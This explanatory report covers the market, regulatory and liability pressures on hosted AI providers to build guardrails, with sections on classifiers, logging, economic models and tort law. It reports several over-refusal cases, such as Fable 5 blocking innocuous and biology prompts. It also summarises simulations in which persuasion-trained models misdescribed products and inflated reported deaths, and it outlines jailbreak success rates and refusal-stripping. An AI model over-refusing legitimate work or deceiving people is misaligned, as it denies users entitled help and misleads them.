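# Market and legal pressure on cloud-based AI companies to build safety guardrails

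## What guardrails are and who can press a provider to build them

AI guardrails are measures that limit harmful use of an AI model. They include refusals that developers train into the model, automatic filters on what users send and what the model returns, age checks, account monitoring, and bans. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that they run on their developer's servers and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface. The developer, here called the provider, handles every request and can refuse any of them.

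Guardrails cost a provider money. Filters use computing power, reviewers draw salaries, and customers whose legitimate questions are refused may go to a competitor. Much of the harm that guardrails prevent would fall on people who never bought anything from the provider. Economists call such harm an externality because it does not enter the seller's accounts. Outside pressure may still lead a company to build guardrails, since customers, investors, courts, regulators and the press can all make harm expensive for the provider. Founders and staff may also want guardrails regardless of that pressure, or expect the law to require them soon.

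### One request through a hosted service

If someone wants working code to break into a hospital's network, the provider can act before they ask for it, by deciding who may open an account and which models the account can reach. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Such vetting takes staff time and loses sales. It also does little against an attacker who signs in with a real customer's stolen credentials, a form of misuse described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

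The request then meets an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller AI model that only sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable. On Fable models, the classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If they flag the hospital request, the app tells the user and passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. Anthropic charges nothing when it blocks a cybersecurity request before any output, but it bills for requests that its biology filters stop, to make organised probing of the filters expensive.

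Filters also add delay. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) used a current NVIDIA processor to time a small model of the size used for filters. One short verdict took 26.8 milliseconds, and four checks on a long answer took 107 milliseconds. Their company is designing a chip to remove this delay, so they have a reason to emphasize it. The delay is still short compared with the several seconds that a long answer can take.

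If the filter misses the request, the model itself may refuse. Developers train it to do this by showing it examples of safe answers, then rewarding responses that human raters or another AI system prefer (Stamos, *AI Safety Part I*, 2026). The provider pays for this training mostly once, and it adds no separate check to each request. But the refusals are unreliable. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite 2025 experiments in which simple automated attacks got past a dozen leading safety-trained models every time.

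An output filter reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it midway. Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of the drawbacks. In the company's tests, its first pair of input and output classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's guardrails, from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers also used 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the replacement, says these drawbacks had limited how widely the company could use the system.

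The replacement works in two stages. A probe, which is a classifier that needs little computing because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed, screens all traffic. Only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier that reads the question and the answer together. This adds roughly 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real traffic the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Google DeepMind has built something similar for its Gemini models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that its probe sends about 8% of traffic to a stronger model, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running the stronger model on everything. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, appears to spend more. Stamos puts OpenAI's runtime safety model at up to 16% of the computing power used to answer requests.

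The computing bill can therefore be small, but over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, is harder to fix through engineering because it depends on where the provider draws the line. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company said that the safeguards triggered in under five percent of sessions on average, but Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that users complained within a day about refusals of innocuous prompts. The model launched with almost every biology query blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. An update in August then cut the biology blocks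 by about 85%. Refusing some customers allowed the company to start selling to the rest, which partly answers the opening question.

Outsiders have also measured over-refusal. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a screening system for genetic designs, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence of both kinds. A high refusal rate on toxins is therefore poor evidence of good judgement unless the refusal rate on harmless sequences is reported with it.

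Some attacks can be detected only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, or spread a break-in over many sessions and accounts. To catch this, the provider has to keep logs. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept all prompts and replies on its most capable models for 30 days, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out to corporate buyers that this requirement overrode contracts promising business customers zero retention. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes that passage, and its headline indicates that OpenAI, Anthropic's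 main competitor, did not adopt the same requirement.

After the automatic systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved Anthropic employees can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Banks, law firms and drug companies found even this hard to accept, because strict rules govern who may see their data. After talks with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a version in which the customer stores the records and has its own staff review the flags. Anthropic does not charge for this service, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

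The last layer is banning the customer. The provider loses that customer's payments, and loses more if the customer turns out to be a legitimate security tester. A banned customer can also try to open another account, and the provider must then rely on its account checks again.

### Why hosting matters

All of these layers work because the provider stands between the user and the model and can see what people do. Anthropic's transparency page lists 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026 from hash matching alone, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months and that the public learned of it from the company's own risk report. Outsiders can't see this activity themselves, so anyone who wants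 to press a provider over a failure of this kind depends heavily on the provider to disclose it.

The provider can also change the model for every customer at once, without any of them having to install anything. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on some requests about AI development. By the next day, researchers were accusing Anthropic of "secret sabotage", the phrase in the headline of Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A day later, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, posted the company's apology and its promise to make the limits visible that week.

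A provider can cut off access just as quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until 1 July. A provider is also easy to find, because it has an address, a bank account and lawyers, and a court or an agency can serve papers on it.

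With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, nearly all of this disappears. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, and cannot repair or recall them. The copies keep the refusals trained into the model, but users can strip them out. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, estimate that this costs under $200, and Stamos describes a later technique that takes minutes on a home graphics card. People may still be able to sue the developer, but a court order will not add a filter to copies that others already have.

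As of December 2026, three companies sell access to the strongest hosted models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, owned by SpaceX, sells another well-known model, Grok. Staying in this group is very expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share offering, puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Many businesses reach these models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but Anthropic's retention rule applied on those platforms too. A handful of companies therefore set the guardrails for a very large number of users, and pressure on any one of them can affect many of those users.

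### Four channels of pressure

When a model harms outsiders, its provider loses no money until someone makes it pay. This happens in four main ways.

- Customers and investors withhold money. A business that no longer trusts a model stops paying for it, and investors who fear lawsuits or a ban pay less for the shares.
- Courts order damages, and defending a case is expensive even for a provider that wins. SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, which OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) links to sexual images that Grok produced.
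- Regulators impose fines or close a market. SpaceX has warned investors that investigations into the Grok images could cost it access to some countries, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).
- Bad publicity damages a provider's reputation, which drives away users and recruits and draws the attention of the other three groups. It can work within days, as the apology over Fable 5's hidden limits showed.

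The same channels can also create pressure against guardrails, depending on who uses them and what they stand to lose. Business customers got Anthropic to give up some control over their data. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to the retention rule, along with unpopular models and a strong release from OpenAI. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that shareholders will complain each quarter that less cautious rivals have pulled ahead. It also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove safeguards.

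### Misuse and harm to the user

Misuse means using a model to harm other people, as in the attack on the hospital. A chatbot can also harm the person talking to it, for instance by encouraging self-harm. These two kinds of harm require different guardrails, and the pressure to build them comes from different sources.

A user who is harmed is the provider's own customer, and a record of the conversation usually exists. The user or the family can sue, consumer-protection agencies have an obvious interest, and parents who read about the case may cancel a subscription. Victims of misuse, by contrast, have no contract with the provider and may never learn which model the attacker used. Suing the provider is also harder when a criminal directly caused the damage. Customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers unless the misuse also threatens them, as credential theft does, so more of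 the pressure has to come from regulators and governments. The Grok images are an intermediate case because they were misuse, but many of the victims could recognise themselves and complain.

Investors do not supply the missing pressure. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a prospectus exists to tell shareholders how they might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing offers little to everyone else who bears the risk. The externality remains, because investors care about a catastrophe to the extent that the company would pay for it, and no company could pay for the largest ones.

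### Pressure and cause

When a provider adds a guardrail after a family sues, the lawsuit may not be the cause. The provider may already have been building the guardrail, or the incident that led to the lawsuit may have alarmed its engineers enough that they would have built it anyway.

Staff values are a serious rival explanation, at least at some companies. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. People who believe this don't need a court order to build filters, and a company that competes to hire them has to take some account of their views. Another explanation is the company's mission. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the guardrails required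 for each dangerous capability, in September 2023, almost three years before the export controls. A third is expected regulation, which is the hardest to separate from the other two because a company can act on a law that does not exist yet. Anthropic now links its risk assessments to the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and it has called for binding rules that apply equally to its competitors.

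The details of a case sometimes help show why a company built a guardrail. Fable 5 already had its unusually broad cybersecurity filters on 9 June, before the government's order, so the order cannot have caused them, though the expectation of something like it might have. The government had acted on a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested the claim and concluded that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could do the same. After the order, it nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and flags more harmless coding requests as a result. Government pressure is by far the most likely reason for this filter, because by its own account Anthropic saw little danger in what it was blocking.

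## What economic models predict about a provider's spending on safety

The government's order probably explains the last of Fable 5's filters, but a provider might build many guardrails without an order because they pay for themselves. Economists model how much a company would spend on safety if it cared only about profit. Any spending beyond that amount needs another explanation.

Research on ordinary products gives some reason for optimism about AI providers' spending on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early paper on competition between AI companies, starts from the accepted view that markets reward companies for making their products safe. According to the paper, markets fail to do this when buyers cannot judge a product's safety, or when the harm falls on people other than the buyer and seller.

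### A provider and the businesses that build on it

Many people use a hosted model through another company's product. A travel agency, for instance, may run a customer-service chatbot on a provider's model. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency would pay extra for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes this supply chain mathematically, with one provider and several competing downstream firms, meaning businesses that build their own products on the provider's model. Events happen in this order:

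1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI model.
2. It bargains with each downstream firm separately over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the total determines their prices.

Each party foresees the later steps, so Tsoy starts with the last step and works backwards. In the basic version, accidents cost the provider nothing. Its only reason to make its model safer is that firms will pay a higher fee for a model that saves them money.

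Accidents enter through the cost to a firm of supplying one unit of its service:

c = a + b / (n_eff)^β

- c is the cost per unit, including the fines and lost reputation that accidents cause.
- a is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained model. It can still include some accidents, because a model that never took any risk would be less useful.
- b is the extra cost that comes from imperfect training. The larger it is, the more money safety training saves.
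- n_eff is the effective amount of safety training. It equals k + n^ρ, where k is the number of training examples the firm collects and n is the provider's number, plus one for the safety the model starts with. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general examples help a travel agency less than its own do.
- β measures how quickly more training reduces accidents.

Suppose a is $1.00, b is $0.20 and β is one half. Each unit then costs $1.20 when n_eff is 1, $1.10 when it is 4 and $1.05 when it is 16. Each halving of the avoidable cost takes four times as much training, so eventually the next example costs more than it saves, and a firm that cares only about profit stops training at that point.

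Competition moves that point. A firm with lower costs earns more on each sale and also takes sales from its rivals. Those captured sales raise the firm's own profit but not the industry's total, so Tsoy finds that downstream firms push safety above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. For example, with five firms, fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put total safety training about 53% above that level. But competition also shrinks each firm's business, so each firm finds less safety worth paying for as more firms enter.

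Tsoy's result that competition improves safety also depends on accidents hurting the firm whose product causes them, so that unsafe behaviour loses money. In El and Zou's simulations (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025), unsafe behaviour instead helped to win customers. They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models sold more and won more votes, but they also began to misdescribe the products, and in one case inflated the number of deaths reported in a news article.

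An improvement to the provider's model helps all the downstream firms at once, but the provider pays the whole cost and gets back only part of the saving through its fees. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it gets half. With fees per token (a small unit of text that AI models process), it gets less. Receiving only part of the saving can sharply reduce the provider's spending. If it receives half and ρ is one half, it does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms also do some of their own.

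The finished products may still be just as safe. In Tsoy's model, firms that do their own training make up exactly what the provider leaves out. The industry then wastes money, because each firm repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The provider's choice determines the product's safety only when the provider trains so much that the firms add nothing. In that case it may spend either more or less than the industry would like, since weak bargaining power reduces its spending while rivalry among its customers raises what they will pay.

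### A filter that nobody will pay for

In a hypothetical example, a filter would cost the provider $10 million to build and would save the downstream firms $16 million in refunds, complaints and lost customers. Building it would leave the industry $6 million better off. But the provider has to build the filter before it negotiates the fees, so it will already have spent the $10 million, whatever the firms agree to pay. If the two sides split the $16 million equally, the provider receives $8 million and loses $2 million overall. The provider expects this loss, so it doesn't build the filter.

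The firms could solve the problem by promising in advance to pay $13 million, which would leave each side $3 million better off. Tsoy finds that firms in this position are collectively willing to compensate the provider, but that one-to-one bargaining over fees doesn't produce the payment. Each firm would also prefer to let the others pay, because the filter would protect its product anyway.

Now suppose that the filter would also prevent $20 million of harm to outsiders, such as people whose accounts a criminal breaks into with code that the AI model wrote. The filter is now worth $36 million and still costs $10 million. But the harm to outsiders is an externality in the market for access to AI models, so it doesn't change the negotiation. The provider would still lose $2 million by building the filter, even if the harm were $200 million.

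The same gap appears in Tsoy's equations. An appendix adds harm to consumers that no fine covers. This harm changes how much safety spending would be best for society, but it does not appear in the formulas for what the companies spend. Harm to outsiders would work the same way.

Better bargaining would solve only part of this problem. If the filter cost $18 million, it would be worth twice its price to society, but even a perfectly coordinated industry would not build it, because it would save the industry only $16 million.

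Making someone in the supply chain pay for harm to outsiders changes the provider's decision. Every million dollars the firms expect to pay in damages makes the filter worth a million more to them, and so raises the provider's income from it by half a million. In the example, the provider builds the filter once expected damages exceed $4 million, a fifth of the harm to outsiders. Whether courts can be relied on to award even that much is a question for the theory of liability.

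### Floors, audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy tests several ways a government could increase safety spending. One is a safety floor, or legal minimum, for the firms' finished products. A floor below the level they already reach changes nothing, but one above it raises total safety without reducing the provider's training.

An audit of the provider's AI model sets a minimum safety requirement for the provider alone. Firms that use the model respond by doing less training themselves, so a moderate requirement may not change how safe the finished product is. It still saves money, because the provider's training serves all of them. A requirement above the firms' own safety target makes the products safer.

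Fines for accidents raise b in the cost formula, which makes training more valuable to the firms and lets the provider charge more for it. Subsidies reduce the cost of training. A subsidy to the firms raises total safety while they are training, but once they have stopped, only a subsidy to the provider raises it.

Floors and fines also reduce profits. If they are too strict, firms may decide not to use AI, or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid this but need public money. Tsoy also assumes that enforcement is perfect and that auditing doesn't distort the companies' choices. These assumptions are optimistic, because regulators often depend on the provider to tell them how well its guardrails work.

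Another appendix models a provider that is liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same. The provider charges higher fees to cover its new costs, and the firms can afford them because their own costs have fallen. Liability for harm that nobody paid for before usually increases safety spending. It can reduce spending if training prevents few of the accidents, because the extra cost then mostly shrinks the business that the spending would protect.

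This result holds only if fees adjust freely and companies can pay what they owe. It also requires a downstream firm, so it doesn't apply when someone uses the provider's own app, because there is no business customer to share the cost.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard that is too low has no effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the downstream firm.

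The basic version has one provider and one firm. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the provider's AI model, the firm's finished product, or both. The two companies then agree on how to divide the revenue. The provider chooses how safe to make its model, and then the firm can raise the level of safety further. Safer products earn more, but each additional improvement costs more than the last. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

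Suppose revenue equals the product's final safety level, each company's cost is the square of its safety improvement, and the two split the revenue equally. Without any rule, the provider raises the model's safety to 0.25 and the firm adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires finished products to reach 0.49 but sets no requirement for the provider.

The rule lowers the product's safety to 0.49, even though the product was safer than that without it. The provider knows that the firm now has to reach 0.49 even if the provider does no safety work, and that the firm will accept this because a tiny profit is better than none. The provider therefore spends nothing on safety and leaves all the work to the firm.

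| Rule | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety is small here only because the floor is close to the old level. With the same numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and a floor of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter.

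A floor on the firm backfires only if it is lower than the safety level the companies would reach on their own, and if the provider earns more by investing just enough to keep the firm in the market than by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some floor always meets both conditions as long as each company gets a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share is larger.

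In the last row of the table, with floors on both companies, safety doubles and both profits rise. The companies wouldn't reach this result by themselves, because once the provider had done its part, the firm would gain by doing less than it had promised. A law makes the firm's promise credible, which gives the provider a commercial reason to ask for regulation. In this case the provider would want the law to bind its customers, whereas Anthropic has asked for rules that bind its competitors.

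Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring in the newer model to its different cost function and more detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The equations suggest that the difference lies more specifically in how firms respond when the provider does less. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, a firm under no rule adds 0.25 however safe the provider's model is, so a provider that does less makes the final product worse and loses revenue. The floor removes this deterrent by forcing the firm to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, firms aim for a fixed total, so those that train at all make up the difference with or without a law, and a floor below their target gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

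Which description is more realistic depends on the guardrail. A travel agency can put its own filter on its chatbot if the provider's filter is poor. But it can't replace account monitoring that catches an attacker working through several companies at once, because only the provider sees all of that traffic. If a rule requires this kind of guardrail only from downstream firms, they may be unable to comply.

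A provider can also respond to a rule by changing how it releases its model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies laws that exempt "open-source" models from some duties, as the EU's AI Act does. The regulator chooses how open a model must be to qualify and the penalty for a less open one. If the definition is demanding and the penalty is small, the provider keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. A larger penalty can lead the provider to open the model just enough to qualify, but may drive it out of the market if the definition is demanding. The penalty must be larger to change how a provider releases a strong model, because strong models earn more when closed.

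Qiu and colleagues find that a law that puts duties only on closed models gives the maker of a weaker model a reason to publish its parameters. Their calculations leave out safety risks, but publishing the parameters removes guardrails that depend on hosting, such as filters and monitoring.

### When providers race each other

Competition between downstream firms can increase safety spending, but competition between providers may reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release to do more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. When the first company to release gains a lot, even a short delay can be expensive.

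*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the companies finish in 18 months when they compete, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%.

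This difference arises because each company wants the prize and counts only its own share of the loss that its speed might cause. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap in risk if the starting risk were 75%, and 69% if it were 25%. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively.

Gan took the speed and the danger from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the strength of the contest includes the effect of anything else that makes companies hurry, such as overconfidence.

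In this model, more safety work reduces the risk much less than slowing down does. If every company put a quarter of its computing power into safety, five times the baseline, the risk would still be 53.6%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

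Companies that care only about profit may still choose not to race each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two firms that can watch each other's progress and change speed at any time. A disaster would end the profits of both. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If the risk is high, both firms hold back to protect their own profits. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its latest models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

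Misuse of a provider's model, such as for fraud or a break-in, may be terrible for the victims, but it rarely threatens to put the provider out of business. The mutual fear that could slow a race towards catastrophe therefore does little to protect the victims of everyday misuse.

Safety spending also depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that the industry puts more of the same total into speed when more firms share it. But rivalry can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay its launch to learn from a rival's experience.

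These racing models deal mainly with speed and catastrophe, and none of them includes a misuse filter. But a filter takes time to build, and a provider loses more by waiting when it is in a race. It may therefore choose a crude guardrail that is ready now over a precise one that would take months. The near-total block on biology questions at Fable 5's launch is consistent with this.

### How far the assumptions hold

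Tsoy's formula describes frequent, fairly small errors. Tsoy assumes that the cost of poor safety training is small compared with a firm's earnings, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The theory therefore applies best to wrong advice and offensive language, and least to attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons.

The formula also leaves out attackers. In it, accidents rise in proportion to use and fall steadily with training, which is reasonable when ordinary customers stumble on a fault by chance. But an attacker keeps trying until something works. If a guardrail fails in 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the failure rate would halve accidents among ordinary users but reduce the attacker's chance only to 63%. A provider that trains its model until customers find the cost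 of accidents acceptable may still have a model that a determined criminal can use.

Tsoy also leaves out over-refusal, where an AI model rejects legitimate requests. Tsoy assumes that firms have already chosen the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and that more training only brings the AI model closer to it, so more safety training never makes a product less useful. For real providers, over-refusal can cost more than the training itself. A provider also has to choose one balance for customers with very different needs. For example, a bank may want stricter filters than a security tester can work with.

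Tsoy's model assumes that all downstream firms have the same costs. In an appendix version where costs differ, the provider behaves in broadly the same way, responding to the combined value of safety to all its customers. A small group that needs much stronger protection may then have little influence on the level of safety everyone gets.

Tsoy finds that a provider's investment, at least of the kind Tsoy studies, is the same with several providers as with one. A firm that can threaten to switch providers pays a lower fee, but an additional unit of safety is worth the same to it. The result holds only if switching is costly, because otherwise price competition would leave the providers with no profit. The analysis also leaves out the race to release new AI models first.

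### Predictions that data could test

The central result about competition is hard to check because it compares what firms spend with what they would spend if the whole industry acted as one. Data on actual spending are also scarce. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and that its concern about underinvestment rested on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

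Outsiders could test some of the models' predictions. In Tsoy's model, when a provider loosens a guardrail, downstream firms add protection until the product is as safe as before, whereas in the model by Laufer and colleagues, the downstream firm adds no more than it already did. Researchers could check whether companies that sell biology software built on Fable 5 added filters after the August update loosened the model's own. Another test would be a new, weak law that applied only to downstream firms. Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that the provider would then do less safety work, while Tsoy's predicts no change.

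Researchers could also test Tsoy's model against prices and contracts. The model implies that if a court moved liability from downstream firms to providers, access fees would rise but products would stay equally safe. It also implies that providers do more safety training when they charge subscriptions than when they charge per token. A fair comparison of subscription and per-token providers would have to account for the size and type of customer, since large companies may prefer one kind of contract and also demand more safety.

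Racing models imply that providers cut testing short when a rival is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this pattern in a short, simplified race, but the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment covered only risks to the players. Release dates and published testing periods could show whether real companies do the same. Companies might not, because an unsafe release can damage their reputation for longer than a late one, a possibility the *International AI Safety Report* also raises.

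The prediction about outsiders is the easiest to compare with what providers have done. If only customers' losses mattered, providers would work hard to prevent errors that embarrass their customers and do little to prevent harm to outsiders. Anthropic didn't follow this pattern with Fable 5's biology filters, since it turned away paying customers mainly to protect outsiders. It must have expected some other loss without the filters, or cared about the harm itself. If b, the penalty for poor safety, included every such motive, the formula would predict nothing, because any amount of spending would fit it.

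## What liability theory predicts and how insurers have responded

A lawsuit can make the provider pay for harm to outsiders. Economists who study accident law ask when the threat of damages will lead a company to take the precautions that are worth their cost. Insurers may have to pay those damages, so they also have a reason to care which guardrails a company has.

### Who should pay

Many economists hold that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, an idea that most writers credit to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If someone uses a hosted model to break into a hospital's network, the criminal, the hospital and the provider could each have prevented it. The criminal could have refrained at no cost, but the police may never find them, and few criminals could pay for the damage. The hospital could have installed a security update, and the provider could have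 built a better filter. The update may be cheaper when only one hospital is considered, but the filter protects every hospital.

The law can give more than one party a reason to be careful. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes a rule under which the injurer pays unless the victim was careless, and shows that both sides then do best by taking proper care. He also lists vicarious liability as a remedy for cases where the wrongdoer cannot pay, in which someone with some control over the wrongdoer pays instead. A cloud-based AI provider has such control over its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model does not.

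### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a provider pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, according to Shavell, and courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that criminals will use a provider's model to do $1 billion of damage to hospitals. A guardrail that costs $6 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. Average yearly damage would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so society would gain $4 million a year if the provider built the guardrail.

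A provider that always has to pay damages in full builds the guardrail under either rule. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $20 million a year in damages without the guardrail. With it, the provider pays $16 million, of which $10 million is damages and $6 million is the cost of the guardrail. Under negligence, a court would find the provider careless for leaving out a guardrail worth more than it costs, so the provider would again owe $20 million without one. With the guardrail, it owes the hospitals nothing and pays only the $6 million.

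Suppose the model earns $8 million a year after the provider has paid for the guardrail, but still causes $10 million a year in harm. Under negligence, the hospitals bear that harm, so the provider sells the model. Under strict liability, the provider would bear it and lose $2 million a year, so it keeps the model off the market. Shavell showed more generally that negligence leads careful people to do too much of a risky activity.

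Strict liability also rewards research. A provider that invented a filter that cut the chance to 0.5% would save another $5 million a year in damages. Under a negligence rule it would save nothing, because a court is unlikely to find a company careless for failing to invent something.

Negligence also demands more of courts and victims. A court has to determine which guardrails were worth their cost and whether the provider had them. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of his own longer article, argues that victims of AI harm will struggle to prove negligence because they must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and declining to release the model doesn't count. Competitors' published results could help them. For example, Anthropic's newer filter needs little computing power, which makes it harder for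 another provider to argue that filtering is too expensive.

Courts will sometimes misjudge whether a company took reasonable care. Shavell notes that companies that can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable may take more care than is worthwhile to avoid being wrongly held liable. An AI provider might do this by refusing more legitimate requests.

### Where liability falls short

A provider that cares only about profit builds the guardrail if doing so saves at least $6 million in damages, but in practice the saving may be smaller.

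To win, the hospitals must show that the provider's model contributed to the attack. They may not know which model the criminal used, and the provider holds most of the records. Suppose they can prove causation only half the time. Under strict liability, the provider's damages then average $10 million without the guardrail and $5 million with it. The guardrail costs $6 million but saves only $5 million, so the provider doesn't build it. Liability may even discourage account monitoring, because a provider that keeps no logs is harder to sue.

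Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to offset the injurer's chance of escaping liability. If victims win half the time, a court can double the damages to $2 billion, and the guardrail again saves the provider $10 million. But this works only if the provider can pay the higher damages.

An injurer who cannot pay in full is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Similarly, if a provider can pay at most $400 million, the $1 billion attack costs it only $400 million. Cutting the chance of that attack by one percentage point reduces the provider's expected liability by $4 million, so under strict liability it again doesn't build the guardrail.

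The largest providers could pay far more than $400 million. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. For a company of this size, the judgment-proof problem matters mainly in much larger disasters, while a start-up may be unable to pay for an ordinary one.

The table shows the provider's average yearly cost in millions of dollars, including the price of the guardrail. The provider builds the guardrail when doing so lowers its total cost.

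| Situation | No guardrail, either rule | Guardrail, strict liability | Guardrail, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pays for all harm | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Victims prove causation half the time | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Provider can pay at most $400 million | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Both problems together | 4 | 8 | 6 |

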